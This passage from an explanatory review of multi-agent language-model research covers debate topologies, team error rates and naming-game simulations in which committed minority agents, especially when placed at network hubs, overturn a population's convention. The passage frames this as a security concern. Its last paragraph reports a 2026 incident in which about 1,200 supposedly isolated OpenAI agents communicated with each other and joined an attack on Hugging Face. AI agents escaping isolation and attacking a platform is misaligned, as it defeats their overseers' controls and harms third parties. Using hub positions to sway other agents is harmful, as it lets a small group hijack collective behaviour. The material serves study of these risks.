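| Debate with every link | 82.0% | 76.8% | 83.5% | 14,800 |
| Debate with selected links | 84.3% | 78.5% | 85.4% | 4,500 |

Debate over selected links was about two points more accurate than full debate and used about 70% fewer tokens. The fixed ring used equally few tokens but was slightly less accurate than full debate, so the token saving came mainly from having fewer links, and the accuracy gain came from the rest of the method.

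That gain may not come from the choice of links. The method rated agents' reliability, partly with a separate checker, and gave reliable agents more weight in the final vote. Without these weights, its maths score fell to 81.5%, just below full debate. The experiment is therefore good evidence that sparse debate can save money, but weaker evidence that sparse links themselves improve answers.

Here every form of debate also beat a simple vote, unlike in *Debate or Vote*. One possible reason is that Gou and Liu told agents not to follow the majority automatically and to revise only if the feedback exposed a real error or offered a stronger solution. This would give correct arguments an advantage that they lack in the urn model.

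In *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* by Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), whom each agent read made little difference to accuracy. Eight agents each read two others in every round, and the researchers varied how those two were chosen. With GPT-4o mini, average accuracy over five tests was 76.3% when agents always read the same two neighbours, 76.9% when they read two random agents, and 76.3% when a program learned which two each should read. Other schemes also stayed within about a point.

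Groups that stopped debating after three rounds scored 77.3%, about the same as groups that continued for 14, and used about a fifth as many tokens. The newer GPT-5.6 Luna did slightly better with three rounds than with 14 on all three tests the researchers tried, but GPT-4.1 gained nearly five points on maths from the longer debate.

### Independent and coordinated agents on longer tasks

The questions so far have short answers that agents can compare and vote on. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied longer tasks, such as researching a company, fixing software and finding information online. They compared single agents with four kinds of team, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

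| | Tasks completed | "Error amplification" |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Agents that all exchange messages | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Agents with a coordinator | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Agents with a coordinator and some direct contact | 45.2% | 5.1 |

The last column gives the researchers' estimate, from records of the agents' work, of how much extra work failures between agents caused. The figure of 17 for independent agents does not mean that they made 17 times as many errors as a single agent. By the completion rates in the table, independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, only 1.18 times as often. All three kinds of communicating team failed about as often as a single agent. Once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, this measure of errors had no clear effect of its own on success.

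The independent agents also didn't vote. The system joined their outputs without comparing them, so one agent's mistake could go straight into the result. Their poor performance shows that someone has to check or combine the work, but it doesn't contradict the finding that independent agents can do well with a vote.

Teams did better than single agents on some tasks and worse on others. In financial research, teams with a coordinator completed 63.1% of tasks, compared with 34.9% for single agents. One agent could read company filings while another followed the news, and the coordinator could combine what they found. In planning tasks in the game Minecraft, single agents completed 56.8% of tasks, teams with a coordinator 28.2%, and teams whose members worked independently 17.0%. Each step depended on the one before, so the agents had little to divide up. Each team also had the same total budget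 as a single agent, which left each member with fewer steps.

### Agreeing on a convention

Sometimes no answer is right in itself, and agents succeed by agreeing on one. Two programs that exchange dates can put the day or the month first, as long as both do the same. Researchers use the naming game to study how such conventions arise. Two members of a population meet and each chooses a word. They gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. No one is rewarded for getting the whole population to agree.

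In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), Passaro, Flint and colleagues simulated this game with 1,000 to 100,000 agents. The agents chose between two words, such as "tall" and "short", and remembered their last five meetings. Because asking a language model for every choice would have cost too much, the researchers used earlier records of how likely four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, were to choose each word after every possible set of memories.

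They compared a fully mixed population, in which any two agents could meet, with three sparser networks. In the first, every agent had exactly four neighbours. In the second, few agents had more than five. The third was very uneven, with about half the agents having four or five neighbours and a few hubs having 36 to 100.

For three of the four models, populations agreed fastest when they were fully mixed and slowest when everyone had four neighbours. In populations of 10,000 based on QwQ-32B, four-neighbour networks took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long as fully mixed ones, depending on the pair of words. Networks with 16 neighbours took at most 1.8 times as long. Results for Llama were less consistent, and the order of the networks was reversed for three pairs of words.

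Sparse networks were slow to agree partly because neighbours who met repeatedly settled on a local word that conflicted with the one used elsewhere. When the researchers reshuffled the links before every meeting, populations typically agreed 14% sooner.

These local agreements could also help the whole population agree. Llama agents choosing between "young" and "old" never reached agreement in a fully mixed population but always did with four fixed neighbours. When the researchers reshuffled the neighbours, the agents never agreed. In two cases, the network also changed which word won. For example, GPT-4o agents almost always settled on "tall" in a fully mixed population, but nearly always on "short" when each had four neighbours.

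Neither word is correct, but the outcome matters because a convention can be unfair. Hemmatian and colleagues describe an earlier study in which language-model agents settled on a strongly biased convention as a group even though they showed no bias individually, so testing one agent at a time would miss such a bias.

### Overturning a convention

Passaro and colleagues then tested how easily a minority could change an established convention. They started with 10,000 agents that all used the same word and replaced some of them with committed agents that always used the other word. They defined the threshold as the smallest share of committed agents that switched the whole population to their word in at least half of the simulations.

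On the most uneven network, the median threshold across all models and words was 3% when the committed agents were at the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they had the fewest links. Some conventions collapsed without any committed agents, while a few changed only when every agent was committed.

The number of meetings the committed agents take part in explains most of the differences. A rough calculation from the study's figures shows that the best-connected 3%, a random 16% and the least-connected 35% each hold about a sixth of the network's link ends. On the more even network, the three thresholds all correspond to about an eighth. This resembles the averaging models of people's estimates, in which a member's influence matters more than the number of members. Anyone assessing a population's security should therefore count the share of conversations an attacker could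 control as well as the number of agents.

For most models, networked populations were also easier to overturn than fully mixed ones. The next table gives the median thresholds for committed agents placed at random. The "preferred" word is the one agents usually chose when they reached agreement in a fully mixed population.

| | Preferred word, fully mixed | Preferred word, four neighbours | Other word, fully mixed | Other word, four neighbours |
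|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 12.2% | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| Phi-4 | 28.8% | 12.8% | 26.2% | 10.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 43.5% | 42.2% | 23.0% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.1 | 23.7% | 30.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

GPT-4o and Phi-4 had lower thresholds with four neighbours, whether the population had started with the preferred or the less preferred word. For QwQ-32B, the difference was clear only when the population had started with the less preferred word. Llama's preferred words were harder to overturn with four neighbours.

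A likely reason for the lower thresholds is that committed agents are unevenly spread among small neighbourhoods. If 12% of a fully mixed population is committed, each uncommitted agent meets a committed one about 12% of the time. If each agent instead meets only four neighbours, about 7% of agents have at least two committed neighbours. These agents hear the new word in at least half of their meetings, may adopt it, and can then pass it on to their other neighbours.

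The same sparse network can therefore be slow to reach a convention and quick to lose it. Real agents seldom all talk to each other, so a test in which they do could make a real system look safer than it is. But the simulations covered only two words, short memories and four older models. The networks also stayed fixed, while real agents may gain or lose contacts when a convention changes.

Communication can also make a group better able to pursue a harmful aim. According to an August 2026 investigation by the AI evaluator METR, in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated communicated with each other, and many joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face.
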